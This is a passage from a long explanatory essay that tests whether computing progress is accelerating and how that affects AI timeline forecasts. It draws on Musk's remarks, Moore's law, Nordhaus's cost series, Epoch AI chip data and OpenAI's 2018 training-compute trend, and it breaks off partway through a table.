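# Is computing progress accelerating, and does that make AI timelines hard to predict?

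## What Musk said about computers, and how speed differs from acceleration

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it differently. Many timelines extend the past trend of something measurable, such as the computing speed that a dollar buys or the length of the tasks that a program can finish, and assume that the trend will keep its form. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on what form the trend has. Computing has improved very quickly for decades, but the pace could have been steady or rising, and in conversation people tend to confuse speed with acceleration.

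In 2019 Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, called the rate at which computers advance "insane". In 2017 he had argued that AI's growth is very hard to predict and that forecasts of it are always too cautious. He made both remarks off the cuff on stage, so it would be unfair to treat either as a worked-out theory. Together, though, they form an argument whose parts can be checked.

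### The remark in Shanghai

On 29 August 2019, Musk debated Jack Ma, co-founder of Alibaba, at the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. After Ma said he was optimistic and did not see AI as a threat, Musk replied that this sounded like famous last words, then turned to computers. *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, by Boreham and Ding, includes a full transcript, in which Musk says "the rate of advancement of computers is insane". The news agency AFP (2019) quoted him as saying "computers in general". Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), a set of lightly edited extracts, omits the sentence and keeps only the example that followed it. In every version, Musk is talking about computers broadly and doesn't name a quantity that anyone could plot.

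Musk's example was Pong, the video game in which two rectangles knock a square back and forth. Forty or fifty years later, he said, there were photorealistic games with millions of people playing at once. He argued that at any rate of improvement, games would become indistinguishable from reality, unless civilization ended first.

Musk then told Ma that his conclusion would hold even if technology slowed down by a factor of a thousand. One would have to look a thousand or ten thousand years ahead, which he called a tiny stretch of time. He said the same of the roughly 7,000 years since the first writing, given that the universe is 13.8 billion years old. The arithmetic supports him, since repeating the fifty years of progress since Pong at a thousandth of the speed would take 50,000 years, about four millionths of the age of the universe. But his argument is about where technology ends up,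 and it can't be used to predict dates because it is equally compatible with human-level AI arriving in ten years or in ten thousand.

(Strictly, "any rate of improvement at all" is too weak a condition. If each year's improvement were half the size of the last, games would go on improving for ever and never get past a fixed ceiling. Musk needs improvement that does not fade away.)

He then said that technology changes incredibly fast and is "outpacing our ability to understand it", which is closer to the question of prediction. His claim compares two speeds, neither of which he measured. It could also be true without any acceleration, since a technology that improves by a constant percentage each year will eventually outpace any understanding that grows by a fixed amount each year. Later in the debate, Musk said computers would "soon" surpass people in every way, but he did not say how soon.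 He gave a timeframe in April 2024, when he predicted AGI within two years, as Sherwood News recalled in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* (2026).

### The "double exponential" of 2017

Musk made the argument about prediction in Washington, D.C., in July 2017, at a research conference on the International Space Station. He was there mostly to discuss rockets. ISS National Lab's *SpaceX Founder Elon Musk Gives Lively and Insightful Discussion on Innovation* (2017), the organiser's account of his conversation with the station's programme manager, Kirk Shireman, mentions AI only in a list of other topics. Musk made the AI remarks while answering audience questions, and Crosbie's *Elon Musk Explains How A.I. is Advancing "Like a Tidal Wave"* reports them at length.

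Musk said that people struggle to appreciate how far AI has come because there is "a double exponential at work", with hardware capability and the software talent going into AI both increasing exponentially. He said this makes prediction very difficult and that "people's predictions are always going to be too conservative". His evidence was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. According to Crosbie, Musk had called that victory a ten-year jump on what people thought AI could do, and it had exceeded his own expectations too.

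The argument is that two exponentials make AI timelines hard to predict and push the errors in a particular direction. Whether those conclusions follow depends partly on how the terms are defined.

### Growth at a constant rate

The growth rate of a quantity is the proportion by which it grows in a given time: 5 percent a year, say, or a factor of 5 a year. Growth is exponential when that proportion stays constant. If X₀ is the quantity at the start and g is the growth rate, compounded continuously, then after a time t

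X(t) = X₀ · e^(gt)

where e is the constant 2.718… The doubling time T, which is the time the quantity takes to double, follows from setting e^(gT) equal to 2:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

Since the growth rate g is constant, so is the doubling time T. A quantity that grows by a factor of 5 a year has g = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and doubles about every 5.2 months. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

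Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". In a comment thread on the economics site Econlib (2005), one reader asked whether projecting productivity growth of 1.6 percent a year for thirty years is a linear or an exponential forecast. It is exponential, with a doubling time of about 44 years.

Acceleration here means that the growth rate itself rises, so doubling times get shorter. Such growth is called superexponential, and it curves upward on a logarithmic scale. In everyday usage, a quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years could fairly be described as speeding up, because it gains more each year than the year before, even though its doubling time stays the same. Under that looser definition, every exponential trend would be accelerating, so calling one accelerating would add no information.

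### What two exponentials make

Musk described two quantities growing exponentially together. The natural way to combine them is to multiply: twice the hardware and twice the talent give four times the result. If hardware grows at rate a and talent at rate b, the product is

e^(at) · e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t)

This is another exponential, with a constant growth rate of a + b. If each factor doubles every two years, the product quadruples every two years, so it doubles every year for as long as both factors keep their pace. The product grows faster than either factor alone, but it does not accelerate.

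The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives a real example of this in Edge's *The Singularity*. He says that computing power doubles every twelve months because the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years (Moore's law) and the transistors also run twice as fast. Multiplying these two steady doublings gives a faster doubling that is also steady.

A double exponential in the mathematical sense is a different thing, with an exponential sitting inside the exponent. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined it correctly: the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. If the growth rate starts at g₀ and rises at rate k, then

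X(t) = X₀ · e^((g₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1))

The table compares this with the steady cases. Every quantity starts at 1. In the last column, the doubling time starts at two years, but the growth rate doubles every two years.

| Years elapsed | One factor, doubling every two years | Two such factors multiplied | True double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
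| 6 | 8 | 64 | about 1,100 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | about 3.3 million |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | about 29 trillion |

By the tenth year, the doubling time in the last column has fallen to about 23 days. After four years, however, the multiplied pair and the true double exponential are still close, at 16 and 20, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference. This point favours Musk, because an acceleration can be under way for some time before anyone can tell it from a steady trend.

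Musk's remark can also be read more generously, with talent raising the growth rate instead of multiplying the result. Suppose each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the yearly improvement. Then the number of researchers sets the growth rate, and if that number grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, which is exactly the formula above. Kurzweil (2004) described a mechanism of this kind in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. He argued that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which adds a second level of exponential growth. Musk's own suggestion in Shanghai that AI will eventually write its own software fits this reading, because the product of the research would then help to do the research.

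This reading assumes a fixed percentage, which may not hold. Barkley Rosser, commenting on Kurzweil in the same Econlib thread, objected that doubling the rate of innovation need not double the rate of productivity improvement if research has decreasing returns. If the easy ideas are found first, and each further 40 percent improvement takes twice as many researchers as the last, then a field that doubles its researchers every couple of years will grow at a constant rate. The mechanism Musk named is therefore compatible with both steady growth and acceleration, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and only measurement can settle which has happened.

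### Jumps, and the choice of measure

Some of Musk's other examples in 2017 describe a third kind of change, a one-off gain. According to Crosbie, he said that graphics processors were ten times better for AI than ordinary processors, and that chips designed for neural networks would be ten times better again and would reach the market within a year or so. A one-off tenfold gain brings later milestones forward (by about 3.3 years if the quantity doubles every year), but growth then continues at the old rate, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. AlphaGo's ten-year jump may be another example. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate at an identifiable date, and one surprising result is not enough to establish it.

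Musk also said that the "degree of freedom" to which AI can apply itself was increasing by ten orders of magnitude a year. Taken literally, this is a factor of ten billion, with a doubling time of about 11 days. It is unclear what one would measure to check this. He explained the idea a little further in Shanghai, where he ranked checkers, chess, Go and finally reality by how many degrees of freedom each has, with AI working its way up. The ranking reasonably describes the order in which AI mastered the games. But the degrees of freedom are a property of the games, so the ranking gives no yearly rate for the programs that play them.

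Computing can accelerate by one measure and not by another, so a claim of acceleration needs to specify the quantity and the years. Kurzweil's 2001 essay reports that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 24 months, which means it grows at a constant rate and isn't accelerating. But when he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century, the line bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so annual growth rose from 26 percent to 41 percent to 100 percent.

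### When extrapolation works

A fast trend is easy to extrapolate if it is steady. Something that doubles every year grows roughly a thousandfold in ten years, and a forecaster can project that growth by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. An error in the doubling time changes the predicted wait by the same proportion. If the true doubling time is 13 months instead of 12, thousandfold growth takes 10.8 years instead of 10.

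If growth is truly double exponential, extrapolating from the current doubling time gives a badly wrong forecast. A forecaster at the start of the table's last column would measure a doubling time of two years and expect a thousandfold increase in twenty years, but it would arrive in six. This is the error Musk described, in which progress comes sooner than predicted.

Acceleration can be real and visible across a century, yet change a ten-year forecast by only about eight months. On Kurzweil's figures, the growth rate of speed per dollar tripled between roughly 1930, the middle of his first period, and 2001, which means that rate rose by about 1.5 percent a year. Someone who ignored this in 2001 and assumed that speed per dollar would keep doubling every year would have predicted the next thousandfold gain in ten years, while Kurzweil's curve puts it at 9.3 years.

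Forecasts can also be too low for a reason unrelated to acceleration, which Kurzweil called the "intuitive linear" view. Over a short period, exponential growth looks like a straight line, so people expect the latest yearly gain to repeat. If a quantity grows from 1 to 2 in a year, a linear forecast gives 11 after ten years, while steady doubling gives 1,024. Kurzweil thought people underestimate progress in the long run but overestimate it in the short run, because over a few years the details they left out get in the way.

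The word "always" in Musk's version raises another problem. If forecasts always erred on the cautious side, a forecaster who noticed this could move every date earlier, which would make prediction easier. Musk more or less gave this advice in Shanghai. After Ma said that 99.99 percent of predictions turn out wrong, Musk later recommended making predictions anyway and adjusting them by their errors. Kurzweil, a firm believer in the double exponential, concluded that the growth of computing was remarkably predictable. Acceleration makes forecasting much harder only if it is large and its form is unknown.

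### Four premises

Put together, the remarks of 2017 and 2019 suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Computing improves fast.
2. The growth rate of computing is rising.
3. AI ability follows computing.
4. A rising growth rate defeats extrapolation.

If all four premises hold, timelines based on past trends will tend to predict dates that are too late. Pong is evidence for only the first premise. Supporting the second requires a series of measurements long enough to show that doubling times are getting shorter, and to distinguish that from a single jump. The fourth depends on how large the rise is and whether anyone can work out its shape.

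The third premise is probably the least precise, because "follows" could mean several things. If ability rises by a fixed number of points each time computing doubles, then exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in ability, so ability need not accelerate just because computing does. Ability may also depend on things other than computing, as Musk implied when he mentioned talent alongside hardware.

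The third premise also leaves out uncertainty about how much computing AGI requires, which is separate from uncertainty about growth rates. A forecaster needs that number to turn a trend in computing into a date for AGI, and even a perfectly steady trend doesn't show what it is. Suppose estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of a thousand. The estimated dates then spread over about twenty years if computing doubles every two years, ten years if it doubles every year, and a little more than four years if it grows by a factor of 5 a year. In this respect, faster growth makes the date easier to predict, because computing crosses the whole disputed range sooner.

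## Chips and the falling cost of computing

The argument's second premise, that computing's growth rate is rising, is easiest to test on hardware, because records of chips and computers go back furthest. The best known of these records began as a ten-year forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, looked at the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. (Most components are transistors, the tiny electronic switches that do a computer's work.) According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, when it reached 65,000 components. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* puts the 1965 count at 50 to 60, so Moore was forecasting growth of about a thousandfold in ten years, or a doubling every 12 months. He later said he hadn't expected the industry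 to follow the line very precisely and had only wanted to show that the technology had a future.

The trend line still held up well. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that annual doubling since 1959 amounted to about 65,000-fold growth in components per chip. Part of this growth came from narrower lines on the chip, which shrank from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, making room for up to 25 times as many components in the same area. The rest came from larger chips and better use of the space on them.

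Moore then predicted that by the end of the 1970s the count would double every two years instead of every year. Anyone who had kept to his original forecast would have expected another thousandfold gain between 1975 and 1985, while doubling every two years gives a factor of 32. They would have been too optimistic, the opposite of the mistake Musk says forecasters always make. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people still described Moore's law as the "only stable ruler" companies could rely on, given how the law had actually performed.

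The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) finds that the two-year pace held for about forty years. The often-quoted figure of 18 months came from the industry, and Moore insisted he never said it.

### Four measures that people call Moore's law

How much computing a chip will do depends on the speed of each processor core (the part that carries out one stream of instructions), how many operations a dollar buys, and how many operations a unit of electricity supports. A buyer can't work this out from the transistor count. Smaller transistors were also faster, cheaper and less power-hungry, so for decades all three measures improved together, but they no longer do.

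| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | doubled every year, 1959–1975 | doubled about every two years from the late 1970s |
| Clock speed of one core | rose about 32 percent a year from the 1990s to the early 2000s | roughly doubled in the twenty years after 2005 |
| Operations per dollar | doubled every 1.9 years, 1945–1980, and every 1.1 years, 1980–2006 | for AI chips, doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 |
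| Operations per watt | doubled about every 1.5 years, 1946–2009 | for AI chips, doubles every 2 to 2.7 years |

Operations per dollar is the only measure whose growth sped up for any length of time, and its recent growth rate for AI chips is lower than the rate in the 1990s.

Core speed shows the sharpest change. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) lists the clock speeds of machines going back to the first calculators. The median machine ran at 8 million cycles a second in the 1980s, 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion between 2000 and 2006. Nordhaus mentions an ordinary desktop processor from late 2005 that ran at 3 billion. Around then, heat ended the trend. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach about 6 billion cycles a second in short bursts, about twice the 2005 speed. Twenty more years of the old growth would have made them about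 250 times faster than in 2005. Cores still improve by doing more in each cycle, but chip designers now get most of their gains by running many cores side by side. The change did little harm to AI, because its arithmetic splits easily into parts that run in parallel.

Growth in energy efficiency has slowed more gently. Koomey (2011) measured how many computations a machine can do per kilowatt-hour at full load, taking most of the performance data from Nordhaus, and found that this number doubled about every year and a half for six decades.

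The usual source for AI chips, which specialise in large amounts of parallel arithmetic, is *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 chips from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's published efficiency figures don't quite agree. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the 40 percent. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be growth of only 29 percent a year. Its own example implies a doubling every 2.5 years, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. For complete machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, doubling every 2.4 years, and attributes nearly all of the growth to better chips.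 On any of these figures, AI chips are gaining efficiency more slowly than computers in general did before 2009.

### Two centuries of computing costs

Operations per dollar matters most for AI, because it determines how much computing a given budget can buy. Nordhaus has the longest careful record of it. He gathered data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006, and measured their speed relative to manual calculation. One unit of computer power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Early machines could only add, so he compared them by how fast they added. He compared later machines using formulas that also counted memory and multiplication, and still later ones using suites of real programs. His costs included the price of the machine, spread over its life, and the cost of running it.

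Linking so many different tests could let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked the result for a recent desktop computer directly. It did 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions in about six minutes, which made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. His index had given a figure of 410 billion, which is close for a comparison across eleven orders of magnitude.

Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after 1944. A statistical test identified that year as the most likely break in the trend, but could not distinguish it from the years on either side. Earlier progress was modest. At a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five events.

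The table restates Nordhaus's decade-by-decade estimates as growth in the computing power a dollar buys. The last column shows how far off a ten-year forecast would have been if the forecaster had assumed that the previous period's rate would continue.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten-year forecast from the previous period's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | – |
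| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years | 86 times too low |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years | 1.3 times too high |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years | 1.9 times too high |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years | 4.3 times too high |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years | 194 times too low |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | 3.9 times too high |

Four of the six forecasts come out too high, so Musk's "always too conservative" is wrong for this record. But the two that come out too low miss by far more, and a forecaster who lived through 1945 or 1985 would have partly agreed with him. The exact sizes of these misses deserve little weight, because only the breaks of 1945 and 1985 are clearly statistically significant, and the data are consistent with unchanged growth after 1995. Nordhaus could not explain why growth was slow in the 1970s.

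The table also differs considerably from Kurzweil's smoothly accelerating curve. In Nordhaus's data, costs hardly change before the war, then start falling much faster. The decline slows over the next forty years and then speeds up sharply again. Uncertain data may explain part of the disagreement, since Nordhaus warns that sources on the earliest machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Still, a sudden speed-up in the mid-1940s would look like moderate progress when averaged over Kurzweil's first period, 1910 to 1950.

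The growth rate also depends on what counts as a computer. Over roughly the same decades, the US government's price indexes for computers fell by about 18 to 31 percent a year, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing power fell by 51 to 58 percent a year. Nordhaus attributes part of the gap to people increasingly buying things other than computation. The desktop processor of late 2005 cost $218, but the computer containing it cost $809, and the disk drives, ports and assembly that made up the difference were getting cheaper much more slowly.

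### How strong is the case for superexponential growth?

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues formally tested whether progress was accelerating. They used six historical data series, compiled by Koh and Magee, on information storage, information transmission and computation speed. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The tests rejected growth at a constant rate for all six series, and the data were compatible with growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

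This is good evidence that no single exponential fits the past century and a half. It is weaker evidence for steady acceleration, because one large break like the one Nordhaus dates to 1944 would alone make a constant rate fail the test. Data can also be compatible with superexponential growth without showing that the growth rate rises continuously. The six series are not independent either, since storage, transmission and computing all drew on the same advances in electronics. Nagy and colleagues treated their result as a reason to ask whether such trends could last.

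Moore's law has required more and more research to sustain, which is a reason to doubt that computing progress is accelerating. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) divided semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then compared that number with the growth rate of transistor density. The growth rate had stayed roughly constant, but they estimated that sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore halved about every ten years.

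Musk counted talent as his second exponential, and talent in the chip industry did grow exponentially. But it produced steady growth rather than acceleration, an outcome that Rosser's objection to Kurzweil allowed for.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006, before anyone made chips specifically for AI. For recent years, Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. Covering 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years.

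The growth behind that average was very uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as most spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Extrapolating from either period would have produced a badly wrong forecast, because both were part of a single cycle in which a new generation of chips replaced an old one.

The 1.7-year doubling time can't be compared directly with another Epoch AI figure, a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, to show that price-performance has accelerated. The 2.5-year figure compares successive generations of chips, while the 1.7-year figure weights each chip by how much of it people bought, and the two count performance differently. By the newer, purchase-weighted measure, Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That is an average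 gain of 49 percent a year, the same as the average since 2023. This shows no sign of acceleration, though two chips are too few to establish a trend. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts the growth of computing per dollar over the past six decades at about 1.5 times a year, which is again the same pace.

Chip prices change for reasons that have little to do with engineering. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so after adjusting for inflation, the same chip gave 25 percent more performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e appears to give almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because Google designs its own chips and pays only what they cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. If spending shifted towards chips that companies design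 for themselves, average performance per dollar would rise even if the technology did not improve.

Lower-precision arithmetic has also made chips faster, but this is a one-off gain, like the switch to graphics processors that Musk described in 2017. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do in a second. AI developers found that their models work with rather imprecise numbers, so the usual formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 is three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times faster, or 23 percent faster each year if the change took ten years. Epoch AI judges that by 2025 chip makers had taken most of the easy gains, with little or no room to go below 4 bits.

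Published growth rates for chip performance differ mainly in how much they include of the gains from lower precision and from circuits designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. Epoch AI puts growth in raw operations per second at about 20 percent a year before counting either. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, holds the number format at 16 bits and gets 36 percent. The two figures would look like an acceleration if quoted one after the other. The 49 percent figure for performance per dollar mostly avoids this problem because it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as a gain.

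Memory has also become a limit on computing. Processors sit idle when data arrives too slowly, so AI chips use expensive high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from three companies. Epoch AI considers this memory perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and demand for it also raised the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles. A memory shortage can slow gains in operations per dollar even while chip designs keep improving.

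Counting operations can also understate progress. A list of recent work, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, includes an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity counted in 8-bit operations. The first number comes from an index that also takes account of memory and of communication between chips. (Both are totals, so they include the effect of buying more chips as well as better ones.)

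### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of trend forecasts should be, and then checked the answer against history. They start from the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, and assume that it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs fall. The shock nₜ has a typical size K, called the volatility. This model is a random walk with drift, so a bad year has a permanent effect on costs, because each year starts from where the last one ended. A straight line fitted to the data would instead imply that costs soon return to the line after a bad year.

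The forecast itself is simple. Take the average yearly change over the last m years and continue it for τ years from today's cost. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is approximately

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which pile up however well the forecaster knows the trend. The second comes from having estimated the drift on a short record. A small error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance forecast, so its square grows with τ², and a longer record shrinks it. Once the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back (τ larger than m), the second term dominates. (An extra factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for having to estimate K as well, and it only matters for short records.)

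To test this, Farmer and Lafond went back to each possible year and forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, using only the five yearly changes up to that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good years tend to follow good years, so they allowed each year's shock to carry over partly into the next, and the model then matched the size of the errors at all distances. Because they chose the strength of that carry-over to fit the errors, the match in overall size is weaker evidence for the model than the match in how the errors grow with distance.

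Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Further out, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, the opposite of the error Musk described. However, the study left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over their full record. The results therefore apply to technologies that did keep improving, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which ones would.

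Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improve faster are more volatile. But the uncertainty in a forecast date depends on volatility relative to speed, because a given error in cost takes less time to make up when costs are falling quickly. Transistor costs are more volatile than solar panel costs, yet it is easier to predict when transistors will reach a given cost. Their volatility, K, is 0.24 and their yearly fall in log cost is 0.50, so a typical shock equals about half a year of progress. For solar panels the numbers are 0.15 and 0.10, so a typical shock equals a year and a half of progress.

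In the transistor data, for example, 38 years of records give 37 yearly changes. At the average rate, log cost falls by 5 over the next ten years, so a dollar should buy e⁵, or about 148, times as many transistors. For the forecast error, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and multiplying its square root, 3.56, by K gives a standard deviation of 0.86. Allowing for the carry-over between years raises this to about 1.15. Two standard deviations are then a factor of nearly ten in either direction, and the 95 percent range runs from a 16-fold gain to a 1,400-fold one.

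The ten-year forecast range, from a 16-fold to a 1,400-fold gain, is much narrower when expressed in time. The trend would deliver a 16-fold gain in 5.5 years and a 1,400-fold gain in 14.5, so the forecast is good to within four and a half years either way. Even if the forecaster knew the volatility, having only five yearly changes to go on would widen the range to between 5-fold and about 4,200-fold. Epoch AI's series on AI chips covers three calendar years and contains only two yearly changes, too few for the formula to give a finite expected error. That series alone is not enough to justify extending the 49 percent figure by ten years.

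The main alternative to forecasting costs by date is Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. When a cost trend breaks, a forecaster who tracks production is generally wrong too.

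### Fast, fairly steady and mostly predictable

Hardware alone supports the Shanghai remark if "insane" means fast. A seven-trillion-fold increase is extraordinary, and growth of 49 percent a year is far faster than in most technologies. But hardware does not support the claim that growth is accelerating, at least for the period Musk was discussing. Growth in transistor counts slowed in the 1970s, and core speed stalled in the 2000s. Growth in computing per dollar accelerated in the 1940s and again in the 1980s, but AI chips now improve at about the six-decade average rate, which is slower than the rate for computers in the 1990s.

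Hardware costs have also been fairly predictable, if an error of a few years in a ten-year forecast is acceptable. Genewein and colleagues treat the growth of computing as easier to forecast than what that computing will be able to do. Cost forecasts fail when the trend breaks. A forecaster in 1985 who had ten years of data and assumed transistor-like volatility would have drawn a range of roughly twentyfold either side of the trend, but by Nordhaus's figures the miss was 194-fold. His series mixes very different kinds of machine and may well be more volatile than transistor prices, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Breaks of that size have come twice since 1850, and both times forecasts based on the old trend would have been far too cautious.

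## The computing power used to train AI models

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Better chips can increase training compute, but developers can also increase it without waiting for them, by buying more chips and running them for longer.

### The line OpenAI drew in 2018

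In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and compute*, which estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with every two years for Moore's law. The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots fifteen systems, from a 2012 image classifier to an October 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself. Compute rose 300,000-fold between the two, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold rise.

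When a paper described its model fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, which ran on two graphics processors for five or six days, the two methods agree to within 10 percent. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough to track 300,000-fold growth.

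OpenAI later added older systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, so the faster growth after that was a break in the trend. Extending the previous fifty years' trend from AlexNet to 2017 would have given an estimate about 40,000 times too low. This is a much better example for Musk's argument than anything in the history of chips.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends could not be used to predict how long this one would last, and that cost would eventually limit it. But they thought it would be a mistake to feel confident that it would stop soon, because the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, went further at a congressional hearing and said OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five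 years using proven technology.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated what it would cost to sustain this growth. The computing power used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of a computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would have to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. From that starting point, a company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government spending 1 percent of US output, as on the Manhattan Project, could keep up for five or six years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey called Brockman's forecast bold.

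Ben Garfinkel was more pessimistic, according to *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He concluded that if recent progress had required such enormous increases in compute, then each increase had produced less progress than people thought, and progress could not continue at that pace either.

### Extending the line to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, just inside Brockman's five years. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To find where the 2018 line would have been by then, start from AlphaGo Zero, which on Carey's figure used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The 65 months between the two systems allow 19 doublings:

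1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 4,500 times the estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI's rounder figure of tenfold growth a year still gives a result about 2,000 times too high. If the 2018 trend had continued, a model of GPT-4's size would have been trained in autumn 2019. By March 2023, the largest run would have cost between $250 billion and $2 trillion, based on Carey's starting figure of $10 million and the rates at which he assumed hardware costs would fall.

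Training compute had fallen below the trend line well before GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model when it came out in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That was roughly twice AlphaGo Zero's total, while the line predicted more than 500 times that total. It took a while for anyone to say with confidence that growth had slowed. More than a year and a half after GPT-3 came out, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that growth at the 2018 rate could not last long and that a slowdown "may have already begun". They blamed the expense of training and the limited supply of AI chips.

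Carey was right about why the trend would have to end, but his dates were upper limits, and growth slowed long before then. No company came close to spending $20 billion on a training run in 2019. His cost argument ruled out Brockman's forecast but couldn't predict when growth would slow, and a planner who expected the trend to last 3.5 years would also have greatly overestimated compute.

### Why published growth rates differ

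Epoch AI has since measured the trend with many more models. In 2022 its researchers identified three eras: slow growth before about 2010, growth of about fourfold a year after that, and, from about 2016, a separate group of very large models whose compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2024 with three times as many estimates. The table compares its results with OpenAI's.

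| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
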